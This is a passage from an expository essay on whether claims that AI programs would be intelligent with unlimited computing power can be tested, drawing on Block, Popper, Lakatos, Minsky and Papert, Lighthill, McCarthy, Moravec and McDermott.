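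The machine uses almost no computing steps during the conversation, but it needs memory and a great deal of work beforehand. A definition of intelligence that requires efficiency can therefore rule out the table only if it counts the memory or the work of building it, not just the steps between question and answer. David Dowe and Alan Hájek, for example, proposed adding a condition to Turing's test that the program be of reasonable size, so that it has to store its information in compressed form.

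Legg and Hutter accept that, under their definition, any agent that does well in a huge range of environments is intelligent. They "simply do not care" whether it uses a clever algorithm or a gigantic table. Block's table might not score well on their measure, though, because it handles only typed conversation, as Deep Blue handles only chess. To score well, a table would need an entry for each possible history in a vast number of environments.

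McDermott replies that the table might have a mind. He imagines that cognitive scientists one day write a program that accurately models a particular person, Block's Aunt Bertha. The program reads a sentence, works out a reply using its store of beliefs, updates the store, and waits for the next sentence. McDermott says that if computer models of minds are possible, we should accept that this program is as intelligent as Aunt Bertha, even if we leave open whether it has conscious experience.

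Compilers, the programs that prepare other programs to run, routinely rewrite code to make it faster without changing what it does. McDermott applies similar rewriting to the model. He replaces the instruction "read a sentence and respond" with a separate branch for every sentence the judge could type. The sentence is fixed within each branch, so the compiler can work out the reply in advance and store it. It then does the same for each later sentence. Because the conversation lasts only an hour, the rewriting eventually ends, leaving a list of conditions and replies equivalent to Block's table. The program's behaviour never changes during this process, and McDermott sees no plausible point at which it could have stopped being intelligent.

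One weakness is that gradual changes can add up to a real difference even if no single step makes it, as when a man goes bald one hair at a time. A more serious difficulty comes from how McDermott says the table might be built. He rules out having actors work out in advance what Aunt Bertha would say in every conversation, because the table would merely be a recording of the actors' thoughts. But to fill in a reply, the compiler has to work out what the model of Aunt Bertha would type, which in general means doing much the same computation as running the model. The finished table would then be a recording of Aunt Bertha's thoughts in every possible hour, and it is hard to see why that should be acceptable if a recording of the actors' thoughts is not.

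McDermott could answer that the compiler might find shortcuts and never run the model step by step. Still, his argument weakens Block's comparison with a toaster. Apart from a miraculous accident, the only sources anyone has suggested for the contents of a table that answers every possible judge sensibly are minds or models of minds.

### The room that adds

In 1980, the philosopher John Searle imagined a person in a room who knows no Chinese but answers Chinese messages by following instructions in a book. Searle says that this person doesn't understand Chinese, and still wouldn't after memorising the book. *Is it Enough to Get the Behaviour Right?* (Levesque, 2009) replies to Searle by replacing Chinese with a much simpler task, arithmetic. The person in Hector Levesque's room can't add, but receives lists of twenty ten-digit numbers and has to return each total by following a book.

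One possible book lists the answers. Each of the twenty numbers has 10¹⁰ possible values, so this book would need 10²⁰⁰ entries and could not exist. Another book contains the sums of single digits and instructions for working along the columns and carrying. It fits on a few pages, and adding the whole list with it takes at most 228 column steps, but anyone who memorised it would have learned to add.

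Levesque also considers a compromise, a table with the sum of every pair of ten-digit numbers. That takes 10²⁰ entries, far fewer than 10²⁰⁰. To add twenty numbers, the person still has to combine entries, which amounts to ordinary addition with each ten-digit block treated as a single digit. Levesque concludes that no book small enough to exist would let someone get the sums right without being able to add. He thinks that if this holds for arithmetic, we have no reason to trust Searle's assumption that a suitable book exists for Chinese.

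Yudkowsky's *Artificial Addition* expresses a similar thought in a parable about engineers who don't know how to add and try to build a calculator by storing arithmetic facts one by one. Some of them expect real addition to emerge once they have stored enough facts.

Levesque's argument gives us a good reason to infer ability from behaviour, but it only works because books are limited in size. The column method is the only plausible explanation for the right answers because the book of 10²⁰⁰ entries can't exist. An unlimited computer could store that book, so good behaviour would be weaker evidence of a good method. Someone who claims that a program would behave intelligently with unlimited computing power would need another argument to show that it does more than go through a list.

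### What a proponent has to specify

The table below shows how much turns on the definition. It assumes an exhaustive program that really would perform well on an unlimited computer.

| Definition of intelligence | What counts against the program | Would it be intelligent on that computer? |
|---|---|---|
| Universal intelligence (Legg and Hutter) | Lost reward only | Yes, if it does well in enough environments |
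| Calculative rationality (Russell) | A wrong final decision | Yes |
| Bounded optimality (Russell) | Doing worse than another program on the same machine | Possibly, but only on that machine |
| Efficiency in learning (Chollet) | Built-in knowledge and experience | Yes, if it needs little of either |
| Selective search (Newell and Simon) | Search that better use of information could avoid | No, although they leave such computers out of their theory |
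| Adapting with too little knowledge and too few resources (Wang) | Having enough resources | No |

"Intelligent given unlimited computing power" is a contradiction under Wang's definition, which requires intelligence to work with limited resources. It is close to a contradiction under Newell and Simon's, because unlimited computing power removes the problem that intelligence is supposed to solve. A program might still choose carefully what to search, but its results would not depend on doing so.

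Defenders of the performance definitions reasonably reply that the money comparison fails, because living on a small income is by definition about having little and intelligence isn't. A machine that could cure diseases and outplan every government would be just as useful and dangerous if it worked by brute force, whether or not we called it intelligent. Legg and Hutter also compare their definition with the mathematical definition of a random sequence. No finite set of tests can prove that a sequence is random, but mathematicians don't define "random" as "passes the tests we have", because somebody could then construct a patterned sequence that passes them all. Instead, they define the ideal cleanly and accept that we can only approximate it. A definition of intelligence tied to today's computers would have a similar fault, since it would have to change with the hardware.

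This answer defends one way of using the word "intelligent", and people more interested in how a program finds its answers can still use the word as Newell and Simon do. A proponent can avoid the dispute by making a definite claim without the word, such as "this program would win every chess position that can be won" or "this program would learn any of these hundred puzzles from three examples each". Both claims specify the tasks and the standard of success, and the second also specifies the data allowed. Newell and Simon could accept either claim and still say that the program had shown no intelligence.

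## Why no run of the program can refute the claim

Even a claim that predicts an exact result can survive every test. Suppose someone claims that, with enough computing power, a certain program would learn any of a hundred puzzles from three examples each. A research group runs the program for an hour on a large computer, and it solves none of them. The proponent replies that an hour wasn't enough. The group runs it for a year, and then for a year on a machine a thousand times faster, with the same result and the same reply. The reply is logically sound, even though it sounds like an excuse.

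### "Some amount" and "no amount"

The proponent's claim has this form:

> There is some amount of computing power with which algorithm A achieves result G.

A failed run shows only that A did not achieve G with the computing power it used. To conclude that the claim is false, we would also have to show that no larger amount would be enough. No number of failed runs can show this, because a larger amount than any of them used is always conceivable.

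The opposite claim is that no amount of computing power would be enough. One success would refute it, but no number of failures could prove it, since the program might still succeed with more computing power. An example is the claim that language models can never be intelligent, whatever their size.

Popper (1959), in *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, describes the same asymmetry. We can't refute "there are white ravens" by observation, because we can't search the whole world, past and future. For the same reason we can't verify "all ravens are black", though a single white raven would refute it. Popper calls both kinds of statement "unilaterally decidable", because observation can settle each in only one direction. He points out that laws of nature work like prohibitions. The conservation of energy, for example, rules out perpetual motion machines, so one working machine would refute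 it. Popper classes purely existential statements, which assert only that something exists somewhere, as metaphysical because they prohibit nothing that we could observe.

Popper later gave a comic example, which a reader copied out in the forum thread *Karl Popper* (Pelle, 2019). It is the statement that some sequence of Latin verses makes the Devil appear if someone pronounces it in the right way at the right time and place. After any failed recital, there are other verses and other places to try. Popper called the statement non-empirical but still thought it was false, on grounds other than observation.

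An existence claim can become testable when it is part of a larger theory. Popper's example is hafnium, element 72. The periodic table implied that it existed, but every attempt to find it failed until Niels Bohr used his theory to predict several of its properties. Chemists then knew what to look for. Similarly, the claim that some amount of computing power would be enough becomes easier to test if the proponent has a theory of what the program should achieve with less.

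The proponent can't always answer a failure by asking for more computing power, because some programs finish. The five-link semantic network stops after six statements, one of them false, so a single run refutes the claim that it would get everything right on a larger computer. Asking for more works only when extra computing power would change what the program does, for example by letting it search further or train for longer.

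Failed runs can also be evidence against the claim without refuting it. Suppose we think there is a 50% chance that the puzzle program will never work, and a 5% chance that it will start working at each of the next ten tenfold increases in computing power. After five increases have failed, the chance that it will ever work has fallen from one half to one third. After nine, it is one in eleven. Popper argued that no observation could reduce the probability of his statement about the Devil, because in a large enough universe almost anything happens somewhere. A proponent who has some idea of how much computing power the program needs can't argue that failed runs leave the claim just as probable.

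### Four sources of immunity

A claim can escape testing for several different reasons, and some are more suspicious than others.

A failed run can't refute the claim if its proponent doesn't say how much computing power the program needs. For example, an inventor might say that a program would compose string quartets as good as Haydn's "with enough computing power". If the program produces noise on a laptop and then in a data centre, neither result contradicts the claim, because the program might need more power still. If the inventor had named an amount, getting noise from a run with that much power would refute the claim.

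A proponent may also name an amount of computing that nobody can reach. Suppose a linguist says that a program would decipher any ancient script in 10¹⁵⁰ steps. The claim is definite, but that many steps is far beyond Lloyd's limit for the universe, so nobody will ever see the program fail. This alone doesn't count against the linguist's claim, because sorting a hundred items by trying every order would take even more steps, and we can prove that it works.

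A proponent can also name an attainable amount of computing power and then reject the result. For example, a firm says that its program will forecast rainfall accurately on a thousand processors. A client provides them, and the forecasts are useless. The firm says the processors spent most of their time waiting for data from memory, so the program had far less computing power than it needed. The client installs faster memory, but the forecasts are still useless, and the firm says the cables are at fault.

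The physicist Pierre Duhem explained why such a reply is always possible. Gillies, in *Philosophy of Science in the Twentieth Century*, quotes his thesis that an experiment in physics tests a group of hypotheses and can never refute one in isolation. The rainfall test also depends on the assumptions that the code has no bugs, the weather records are accurate and the processors work at full speed. If the forecast is wrong, the firm's claim or at least one of these assumptions must be false, but the forecast alone doesn't show which. Ivanova explains that Duhem thought scientists have no rule for deciding whether to blame the theory or the assumptions around it, and ultimately have to rely on intuition.

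Not every excuse is a good one, though. Joy (1979), in *Pierre Duhem on the Testing of Hypotheses*, argues that Duhem never held that people can save any hypothesis by adjusting something else. The client can test the firm's excuse about memory by measuring what share of the time the processors spend waiting. If it is 2%, the excuse fails.

The philosopher Imre Lakatos proposed judging a whole series of such adjustments. According to his summary on the philosophy index PhilPapers, scientists work in research programmes, each with a hard core of laws that they don't give up and a protective belt of other hypotheses that they revise when something goes wrong. A programme is progressive if its revisions lead to new predictions and at least some of these come true. Otherwise it is degenerating. The firm's hard core is the claim that its program can forecast rain, and its excuses are the protective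 belt. If the firm had predicted that faster memory would halve the errors, and the errors had halved, the excuse would have deserved some credit. So far, each revision has only explained away the previous failure.

Finally, the algorithm or the goal may be so vague that nobody can tell whether a test has taken place. For example, a researcher might say that a network of concepts "with suitable rules" would understand poetry. If the program labels rhymes and metaphors correctly but can't say why a poem is sad, the researcher can either call that understanding or say that the rules weren't suitable yet. The claim would still be untestable if the researcher named an amount of computing power and someone provided it.

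The researcher in Ashley's complaint on Arbital could escape in any of these ways.

### Settling a claim by proof

Proof can confirm or refute some claims that no run could settle. It confirms the claim about the sorting program. An example of a claim it refutes involves a linear threshold unit, one of the simplest components of a neural network. The unit multiplies each input by a number called a weight, adds the results, and outputs 1 if the total is greater than a threshold and 0 otherwise. Training means adjusting the weights and the threshold.

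Suppose someone claims that a single unit with two inputs would learn exclusive-or if we trained it for long enough. Exclusive-or is 1 when exactly one of the two inputs is 1. If the weights are *a* and *b* and the threshold is *t*, the unit has to meet four conditions:

| Inputs | Correct output | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 ≤ *t* |
| 1, 0 | 1 | *a* > *t* |
| 0, 1 | 1 | *b* > *t* |
| 1, 1 | 0 | *a* + *b* ≤ *t* |

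Adding the two middle conditions gives *a* + *b* > 2*t*. Since *t* is at least 0, 2*t* is at least *t*, so *a* + *b* > *t*, which contradicts the last row. *Linearly Unrecognizable Patterns* (Minsky and Papert, 1967) gives the same argument for the reverse task, in which the output is 1 when the inputs match.

Training can only choose values for *a*, *b* and *t*, and the best values get only three of the four cases right. Four lines of algebra rule out success with any amount of computing power, whereas a million failed training runs would have left open the possibility that the next would succeed.

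Exclusive-or is the smallest case of parity, the task of telling whether an odd number of inputs are on. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved a more general result about parity in the 1967 paper and included it in their book *Perceptrons* (1969). It concerns a two-stage machine whose input is a picture made of points that are on or off. In the first stage, each of a set of detectors outputs 1 or 0 depending on some or all of the points. In the second, a threshold unit takes a weighted sum of these outputs. The theorem is that the machine can compute parity for *n* points only if at least one detector depends on all *n*, however many detectors there are and whatever the weights.

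The proof begins by replacing each detector with simpler ones that only check whether all the points in some group are on. This is always possible without using more points than the original detector did. Exclusive-or, for example, equals *x* + *y* − 2*xy*, where *xy* is 1 only when both points are on.

Parity depends only on how many points are on, so we can average the weights over every rearrangement of the points and the machine will still work. After averaging, all groups of the same size have the same weight. If *m* points are on, the number of groups of size *j* that are completely on is a polynomial in *m* of degree *j*, meaning its highest power is *mʲ*. For pairs, it is *m*(*m* − 1)/2. The total that reaches the threshold unit is therefore also a polynomial in *m*, of degree at most *k*, the size of the largest group.

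As *m* goes from 0 to *n*, the correct answer alternates between 0 and 1, so the total must cross the threshold *n* times. A polynomial of degree *k* can cross a threshold at most *k* times. So *k* must be at least *n*, and some detector must depend on every point.

A machine with larger detectors can compute parity, but it may do so very inefficiently. Minsky and Papert show that if each detector only checks whether all the points in a group are on, the machine needs a detector for every possible group, which means 1,048,575 detectors for 20 points. The weight on the largest group must be at least 524,288 times the gap between the totals for patterns with an odd number of points on and those with an even number. They calculate that storing the weights takes more memory than listing every even pattern.

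Better detectors remove the problem, and a formula in the same paper shows how. One threshold unit outputs 1 if at least one point is on, another if at least two are on, and so on up to twenty. The network adds their outputs with alternating weights of +1 and −1. If five points are on, the total is 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 + 1 = 1, and if six are on, it is 0. This network computes parity for 20 points with 20 units in a hidden layer, a layer between the inputs and the output. Two hidden units are enough for exclusive-or. The 20-unit network doesn't violate the theorem, because each hidden unit depends on every point.

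The proof about exclusive-or covered only a single unit, so it does not apply to multilayer networks. Papert (1988), in *One AI or Many?*, recalls that people had read *Perceptrons* as proof that the whole neural network approach was dead, and says that he and Minsky had demonstrated "something much less than this". He describes a later network that learned exclusive-or after 2,232 training cycles, and found it hard to say whether its success or its slowness was more striking.

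In an undated online comment posted under Minsky's name, the writer defends the theorems and suggests something they don't prove: that even a multilayer network can't tell whether a picture shows one connected object or several unless it has roughly as many layers as the picture has points. The writer admits to having no decent proof, and in fact far fewer layers are enough. The network can first link neighbouring points that are both on, then repeatedly link any two points that are already linked to a common point. Each repetition doubles the length of the paths covered, so for a picture with a million points, twenty repetitions cover every possible path and take about forty layers. The layers would be absurdly wide, but this construction still refutes the suggestion.

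### A network that exists and a network that training finds

The best-known positive result about hidden layers is the universal approximation theorem. George Cybenko proved an early version in 1989. The theorem covers continuous functions, roughly those whose output never jumps, with a fixed number of inputs between 0 and 1. For any such function and any margin of error above zero, some network with a single hidden layer stays within that margin of the function's output for every possible input.

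Suppose a network has one input, and the curve it must approximate is one unit wide and never rises or falls by more than one unit for each unit across. A staircase of a hundred equal-width steps can stay within 0.01 of the curve. Each step needs one hidden unit, which switches on where the step begins and has a weight equal to the step's height. Cybenko's units change smoothly, but a steep one is almost a switch. With ten inputs, the equivalent grid has 10²⁰ cells, though better-designed networks may need far fewer units.

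People sometimes cite the theorem to support the claim that a large enough neural network would be intelligent. If intelligent behaviour amounts to a continuous function of a fixed set of inputs, the theorem shows that a suitable network exists, in the same mathematical sense that a table of every reply exists. But Karl Weierstrass proved in 1885 that polynomials can also approximate any continuous function, and few people conclude that a long enough polynomial would be intelligent.

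Whether training would find the network is a separate question. For a perceptron, where training adjusts only the final unit, Minsky and Papert report that the standard procedure will find suitable weights if there are any. Backpropagation, the usual way to train hidden layers, has no such general guarantee. It works out which small changes in the weights would reduce the error, so it can stop at a point where every small change would increase the error, even though a much better set of weights exists.

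With unlimited computing power, we could avoid that difficulty by trying every network up to some size, with the weights rounded to a fixed number of digits. This would find a network that fits all the training examples if there is one, but that network might not be the right one. If we have the correct answers for only a thousand of the 1,048,576 patterns of 20 points, networks that fit all thousand can still disagree about nearly all the others. To choose between them, we need more data or a good reason to prefer some networks to others, and the theorem provides neither.

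### Untestable claims that guide research

A claim that no run could refute can still have value. People who believe that a large enough network would be intelligent have a reason to build larger networks, and they may discover useful things by doing so. Popper himself accepted this in the preface to *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, where he writes that purely metaphysical ideas have been of the greatest importance for cosmology and gives ancient atomism as an example.

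Lakatos offers a way to tell whether an idea is guiding research well. In *Science as Successful Prediction*, an excerpt from his work, he says that a new theory is acceptable only if it leads to the discovery of new facts that its predecessor or rival didn't predict. The return of Halley's comet and the bending of light by gravity, both mentioned in the LSE summary of one of his talks, were surprising predictions that people could check.

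Suppose two teams have translation programs that get 40% of sentences wrong. Both teams believe that enough computing power would make their programs perfect, a belief that can't be tested as it stands. The first team gets ten times as much computing power, still gets 40% of sentences wrong, and asks for another tenfold increase. The second predicts in advance that one tenfold increase will cut its error rate to 20% and the next to 10%, and then measures 21% and 11%. By Lakatos's criterion, only the second team has a progressive research programme.

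The second team's results support its predictions about the error rate. They give weaker support to the belief that the program would eventually be perfect, because the errors might level off at 5%. The results are a good reason to fund the next increase in computing power, but they don't justify a promise about what the program would do with unlimited computing power.

Lakatos's criterion also sets no deadline for a research programme to succeed. By Papert's account, symbolic programs received nearly all the rewards for a decade after *Perceptrons*, and neural networks then came back into favour in the 1980s. Someone who judged neural networks by their new predictions in 1975 could reasonably have called them a degenerating programme and funded something else, but would have been wrong to say they could never work.

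## What the builders of good old-fashioned AI said about computing power

The semantic network researcher in Ashley's complaint is imaginary, and Ashley doesn't name anyone who made the boast. But the people who built GOFAI published their views on computing power, and most of the founders said nearly the opposite. They knew that a large enough computer could solve many problems by trying every possibility, and they took this as a reason to look for better methods. Some did make extravagant claims, but usually about how soon success would come or how general a method was.

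### The obvious method

In *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy, Minsky and two colleagues (1955) proposed the two-month workshop that later gave the field its name. They conceded that the computers of the day might be too slow and too small to simulate many of the brain's higher functions. But they wrote that "the major obstacle is not lack of machine capacity" but that nobody knew how to write programs that took full advantage of the existing machines. They were optimistic about programming, and expected ten people to make a significant advance in one summer.

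One of its topics is exhaustive search. The proposal calls the method inefficient and asks for a theory of efficiency that would exclude it.

John McCarthy had been thinking about this since 1952. His 1956 paper, *The Inversion of Functions Defined by Turing Machines*, calls a problem well defined if a mechanical test will confirm a correct answer in a finite number of steps. The test may run forever on a wrong answer, so a machine that tested one answer at a time could get stuck on the first wrong one. McCarthy's machine avoids this by limiting the steps it spends on each test and returning to unfinished tests later. It could, for example, test answer 1 for one step, then answers 1 and 2 for two steps each, then answers 1, 2 and 3 for three steps each, and so on. The machine will eventually find a correct answer if there is one, but otherwise it will keep searching forever.

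This is an unlimited-computing claim with a proof, and it covers every well-defined problem. McCarthy gives it one paragraph, then calls the procedure extremely inefficient, like looking for a proof of a conjecture by checking all possible English essays. He then considers improvements, such as trying programs that take the problem as their input instead of trying answers directly. That resembles Levin search, which came seventeen years later, although McCarthy has no equivalent of Levin's time limit. He expects each refinement to help with difficult problems but take longer to get started. His main complaint about all of them is that they have "no concept of partial success", so the machine can't tell when it is close.

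McCarthy recalls in a 1982 commentary that the idea hadn't seemed promising even when he wrote the paper. He had spent most of his time thinking about methods that use knowledge of facts, but couldn't yet make them definite enough.

*Empirical explorations of the logic theory machine* (1957), by Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and the programmer Cliff Shaw, describes a program that looked for proofs in elementary symbolic logic. For comparison, they considered an exhaustive search that generates every one-step proof, then every two-step proof, and so on until one ends with the desired theorem. They called it the British Museum algorithm, after the joke about monkeys who type at random until they have reproduced all the books in the museum. The method will eventually prove any theorem that has a proof, but they roughly estimated that it would take hundreds of thousands of years to prove the theorems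 in one chapter of *Principia Mathematica*, the treatise on logic they used for test problems.

The Logic Theory Machine worked backwards. To prove B, it looked for a known theorem of the form "if A, then B" and then tried to prove A. Running on a 1950s computer, it proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in the chapter. Unlike the British Museum algorithm, it could miss a proof that existed, but its designers accepted this in exchange for getting most of the answers within minutes. This early work fits Newell and Simon's later view that intelligence consists in keeping a search small.

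Minsky made the same point in 1961 in *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of the whole field. "In one sense all such problems are trivial," he writes of well-defined problems, because a blind search through all possibilities will eventually find any solution that exists. But for any serious problem, the search takes too long. He cites estimates of 10⁴⁰ move choices for draughts and 10¹²⁰ for chess. He says the chess calculation would still take impossibly long even if every particle in the galaxy were part of a parallel computer running at the frequency of hard cosmic rays. He concludes that we can't expect better hardware alone to solve all our problems.

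In *Artificial Intelligence*, a progress report from MIT in the early 1960s, Marvin Minsky says that the field was limited by the amount of qualified effort available and by "the machine limitations that still prohibit more ambitious experiments". He also says that the major difficulty at the time was how long it took to build machinery, or even to write programs, to test an idea. A researcher in that position would have welcomed a faster computer, and could say so without claiming that it was all anyone needed.

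### Combinatorial explosion

These papers all describe what later became known as the combinatorial explosion, in which the number of combinations a program has to consider grows much faster than the problem itself.

Suppose a household robot can take any of 20 actions at each step, such as opening a cupboard, picking up a cup or turning on a tap. It looks for a way to make tea by simulating every possible sequence of actions. There are 20 one-step plans, 20 × 20 = 400 two-step plans, and 20ⁿ plans with *n* steps. The table assumes that the robot can check a billion plans a second.

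| Steps in the plan | Possible plans | Time to check them all |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 64 million | 0.06 seconds |
| 12 | 4.1 × 10¹⁵ | 47 days |
| 18 | 2.6 × 10²³ | 8 million years |
| 24 | 1.7 × 10³¹ | 530 trillion years |

If the owner buys a computer a thousand times faster, the robot can search plans about two steps longer in the same time, which might be just enough to fetch the milk.

Now suppose the robot has the fast search and also knows that a good 24-step plan for making tea passes through three intermediate situations, six steps apart, such as having a full kettle on the stove. It can then look for four separate six-step plans. Together they require at most 256 million checks, which take about a quarter of a second on the original computer. The knowledge shortens the search more than a computer 10²² times faster would.

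Minsky's survey calls this method planning and describes it as a fundamental improvement because it replaces the original search with a much smaller one. Its success depends on the choice of intermediate situations. If the robot chooses being on the roof as an intermediate situation, it may find a good six-step plan for getting there that doesn't help it get tea.

Another of Minsky's methods is hill-climbing. A program makes a small change to its current attempt, keeps the change if the result is better, and repeats. This requires far fewer trials than an exhaustive search, but it relies on small changes making a small difference. Minsky writes that on difficult problems, most small changes make no difference and a few make a large one. For example, if we change one character of a computer program, the program will usually either behave as before or stop working. Minsky compares such problems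 to flat tablelands, where a climber wanders without learning which way is up.

McCarthy and his contemporaries used the word "heuristic" for a device that reduces a search but may not always work. Much of early AI research consisted of inventing heuristics.

### Lighthill's report and McCarthy's reply

In the best-known criticism of early AI, the Cambridge mathematician James Lighthill accused its researchers of failing to understand the combinatorial explosion. The Science Research Council, which funded British university science, was getting more and more applications for AI research, and its chairman had asked Lighthill for an outsider's opinion. His survey, *Artificial Intelligence* (Lighthill, 1972), is based on two months of reading and talking to researchers. The Council published it in 1973.

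Lighthill writes that one general cause of the field's disappointments was a failure to recognise the implications of the combinatorial explosion. In the 1950s, logicians' results had suggested that a computer could prove theorems by a general mechanical procedure. Those most involved later told him that the explosion was "rapidly cancelling out any advantages from increase in computer power".

He describes the explosion in terms of stored knowledge, which makes it a problem for anyone who hopes a larger database will help. A program may need to combine several facts to answer a question, and the number of possible combinations grows much faster than the number of facts. A thousand facts form about 8 × 10¹² groups of five, and ten thousand facts form about 8 × 10¹⁷, so a program with ten times as many facts has a hundred thousand times as many groups to search.

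In Lighthill's account, the programs that worked were those whose programmers had put in a great deal of detailed human knowledge about one subject. His best example is Dendral, which inferred a chemical's structure from the measured masses of its fragments. He thought this counted against the larger ambitions of AI, because the intelligence came from the chemists. He thought a general-purpose program was as remote as ever.

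Lighthill also quotes predictions from letters that "able and respected scientists" had sent him. They thought that the 1980s might bring an all-purpose intelligence with a human-scale store of knowledge, and that machine intelligence might exceed human intelligence by the year 2000. These predictions were far too optimistic about the 1980s, at least, but they included dates, so anyone could check them later.

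In *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*, McCarthy replies that Lighthill treated the combinatorial explosion as a recent discovery when AI researchers had recognised it from the beginning. The papers from the 1950s support McCarthy on this. He concedes that some people had briefly expected too much from using general-purpose theorem-proving heuristics to solve problems.

Lighthill was disappointed that people had to supply programs with detailed knowledge. McCarthy disagrees with him about this too, saying that finding ways to represent knowledge of the world inside a computer was one of the field's central problems, and that most researchers wanted to make progress on it before trying to get programs to acquire knowledge by themselves. Researchers at MIT were moving in a similar direction. Their *Proposal to ARPA for Research on Artificial Intelligence at M.I.T., 1970–1971*, addressed to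 the American defence research agency, has a section on why they were studying knowledge and learning "Rather Than, Say, Theorem-Proving or Tree-Searching".

McCarthy also complained about exaggeration. He wrote that every now and then someone in AI invents a general scheme that is supposed to handle any problem, provided the machine has the specific knowledge a human would have. His examples are Newell, Shaw and Simon's General Problem Solver and several systems based on logic. In two cases, the belief that everything would fit into the scheme had led to published predictions about what computers would achieve and by when. The inventors were mistaken, and McCarthy wished future ones would be more guarded. He still thought one such scheme would most likely prove adequate eventually.

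This is the closest these texts come to Ashley's researcher. The claim about a general scheme has the same form as a claim about unlimited computing power, but what is missing is knowledge rather than computing power.

McCarthy never came to believe that hardware was holding AI back. Decades later, in a Q&A called *What is Artificial Intelligence?*, he wrote that he thought the computers of thirty years earlier had been fast enough, if people had known how to program them.

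### Moravec's case for more hardware

Hans Moravec, who did his doctoral research on robots in McCarthy's laboratory at Stanford, disagreed. In a 1976 essay, *The Role of Raw Power in Intelligence*, he argued that the computers of the day were millions of times too weak, and that this was distorting the whole field. He compared computing power in AI to engine power in aviation, where no design can fly below some threshold of power, however clever it is, but almost any design can fly well above that threshold.

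In 1998 Moravec estimated how much computing power a machine would need to match a human brain. He began with the retina, the layer at the back of the eye that does the first processing of an image, because researchers had studied it well enough to compare it with computer vision programs. He reckoned that the retina processes about a million small regions of the image ten times a second, and that a program would need about 100 instructions per region each time, or a billion instructions a second. The brain weighs about 75,000 times as much as the retina's processing tissue. If all brain tissue does comparable work for its weight, matching a brain would take nearly 10¹⁴ instructions a second.

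According to Moravec, a typical AI program between 1960 and 1990 ran at about a million instructions per second. Computers improved greatly in those years, but mostly by becoming cheaper and more numerous, so an individual researcher's program had little more computing power than before. If that is right, thirty years of disappointing results are weaker evidence against the programs than Lighthill thought.

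Moravec's estimate could be wrong, because other brain tissue may do more or less computation per gram than the retina, and a program that copies the function of the whole brain may need far more or far fewer steps than one that copies its parts. But he named an amount of computing power, explained how he got it, and expected affordable machines to reach it in the 2020s.

The machines arrived roughly on schedule. In the early 2020s a single high-end graphics processor could do more than 10¹⁴ simple arithmetic operations a second. AI has made enormous progress, and the neural networks responsible for much of it could not have run on the computers of 1976. In that sense Moravec was right about the importance of hardware, and McCarthy's opinion looks harder to defend. However, most of the programs that benefited were new ones that learned from large amounts of data. A GOFAI program from 1976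 gives much the same answers on the new processor, just faster. Moravec's comparison with flying therefore gives the program designs too much credit, since many machines would not fly with any engine.

### What a link means

In the 1960s Ross Quillian wrote the program that made semantic networks popular in AI. He wanted to store word meanings so that a computer could answer questions nobody had anticipated. Each word's definition was a small network of other words, each of which pointed to its own definition. To compare two words, the program worked outwards from both, one link at a time, until it found a word it could reach from both. Given "cry" and "comfort", it found "sad", and reported that to cry is to make a sad sound and that to comfort can be to make something less sad.

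The program was a semantic network limited by computing power. Its computer had room for only a few dozen definitions at a time. A larger machine could have held a whole dictionary, which would have improved the program.

A larger machine could also have searched further from each word, but that would have been less useful. Suppose each word leads to ten others. Within three links, a search reaches up to 1,110 words. In a dictionary of 10,000 words with links placed at random, two searches of that size would share about 120 words. Real definitions aren't random, but a program that searches far enough will still find a connection between almost any two words, and extra speed won't help it identify which connections matter.

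William Woods argued in *What's in a Link* (Woods, 1975) that the links themselves had a deeper problem, because researchers used the same kind of link for quite different purposes without saying which they meant. Woods worked at Bolt Beranek and Newman, a research company near Boston where Quillian had also worked. In one of his examples, a node has two links, one marking it as a telephone and the other giving its colour as black. The node might stand for the idea of a black telephone, which could be useful even if there were no such thing, or it might record the fact that some particular telephone is black. People who look at the diagram supply whichever meaning suits the context, and may not notice that they have done so.

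The link "bird *can* fly" in our earlier five-link network has the same fault. It could mean that every bird flies, that birds usually fly, or that some birds do. Suppose we tell the program that Tweety is a bird and ask whether Tweety flies. Under the first meaning, the answer is yes. Under the second, it is yes until we add that Tweety is a penguin. Under the third, the answer is unknown. Each meaning requires a different rule for drawing conclusions, so until the programmer chooses a meaning, there is no definite algorithm to run on the larger computer.

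An unlimited computer could list every possible rule, much as McCarthy's machine lists every possible answer. To find the right rule, it would also need a test, like the one McCarthy's machine uses to recognise a correct answer. The test would have to compare the program's conclusions with facts about birds, or with what the programmer meant by "can". Neither is in the network, so somebody would have to supply them.

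In *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity* (1976), Drew McDermott, who later argued that a lookup table might have a mind, attacked his colleagues' use of what he called wishful mnemonics. Ireson-Paine explains in an online summary that these are labels for what a programmer hopes a program will do, when the program may do something much simpler. Examples are "understand", "theorem" and "is a". McDermott proposed replacing such a label with a meaningless one and seeing whether the program still looked impressive.

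We can try this on the five links about birds:

- G1 *R1* G3
- G2 *R1* G3
- G3 *R1* G4
- G3 *R2* G5
- G3 *R3* G6

The program works exactly as before. It still derives six new statements, among them "G1 *R3* G6", which used to mean that canaries can fly. But nobody who saw only this version would suppose that the program knew anything about canaries, because readers of the earlier version had been supplying that knowledge themselves.

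The parable *Artificial Addition* makes fun of a possible defense, that five links are too few but the pattern of connections in a large network would give each node its meaning. Its philosophers say that the label "thirty-seven" gets its meaning from a semantic network of relations to other numbers, but their calculators return an error for two hundred plus two hundred because nobody has entered that fact. Another speaker in the parable blames a lack of computing power and calculates from the number of synapses in the brain that machine arithmetic will arrive on 27 April 2031. More memory would let the calculators store more sums, but it would not give them the rule for carrying.

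The joke doesn't refute the defender. The relations between numbers do determine much about them, and a program that had the right relations and could use them would be able to add. But the defender has to say which relations are right and how the program would use them, which is what Woods was asking for.

McDermott also complained about unfinished programs. A researcher would build a first version, list its faults, and describe a second version that would correct them. McDermott objected that people treated the list of faults as though it were the second version. Readers then assumed the problem was solved, and students avoided it because there seemed to be nothing left to do. Like Ashley's enormous computer, the unwritten second version is an imaginary improvement that fixes every failure of the real program, although someone could at least write the second version.

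McDermott ends, however, by saying that most AI workers are responsible people who do good work despite the pitfalls, and that researchers in other fields probably have equally bad faults.

### Cyc and the claim about enough knowledge

One way to give programs knowledge was to type it in. In 1984 Douglas Lenat began the largest attempt to do this, Cyc, at a research consortium in Texas. He and his colleagues tried to write down common sense in a formal language based on logic. They wanted the facts that encyclopedias leave out because everyone knows them, such as that people stay dead once they die, or that a glass of water should be carried the right way up.

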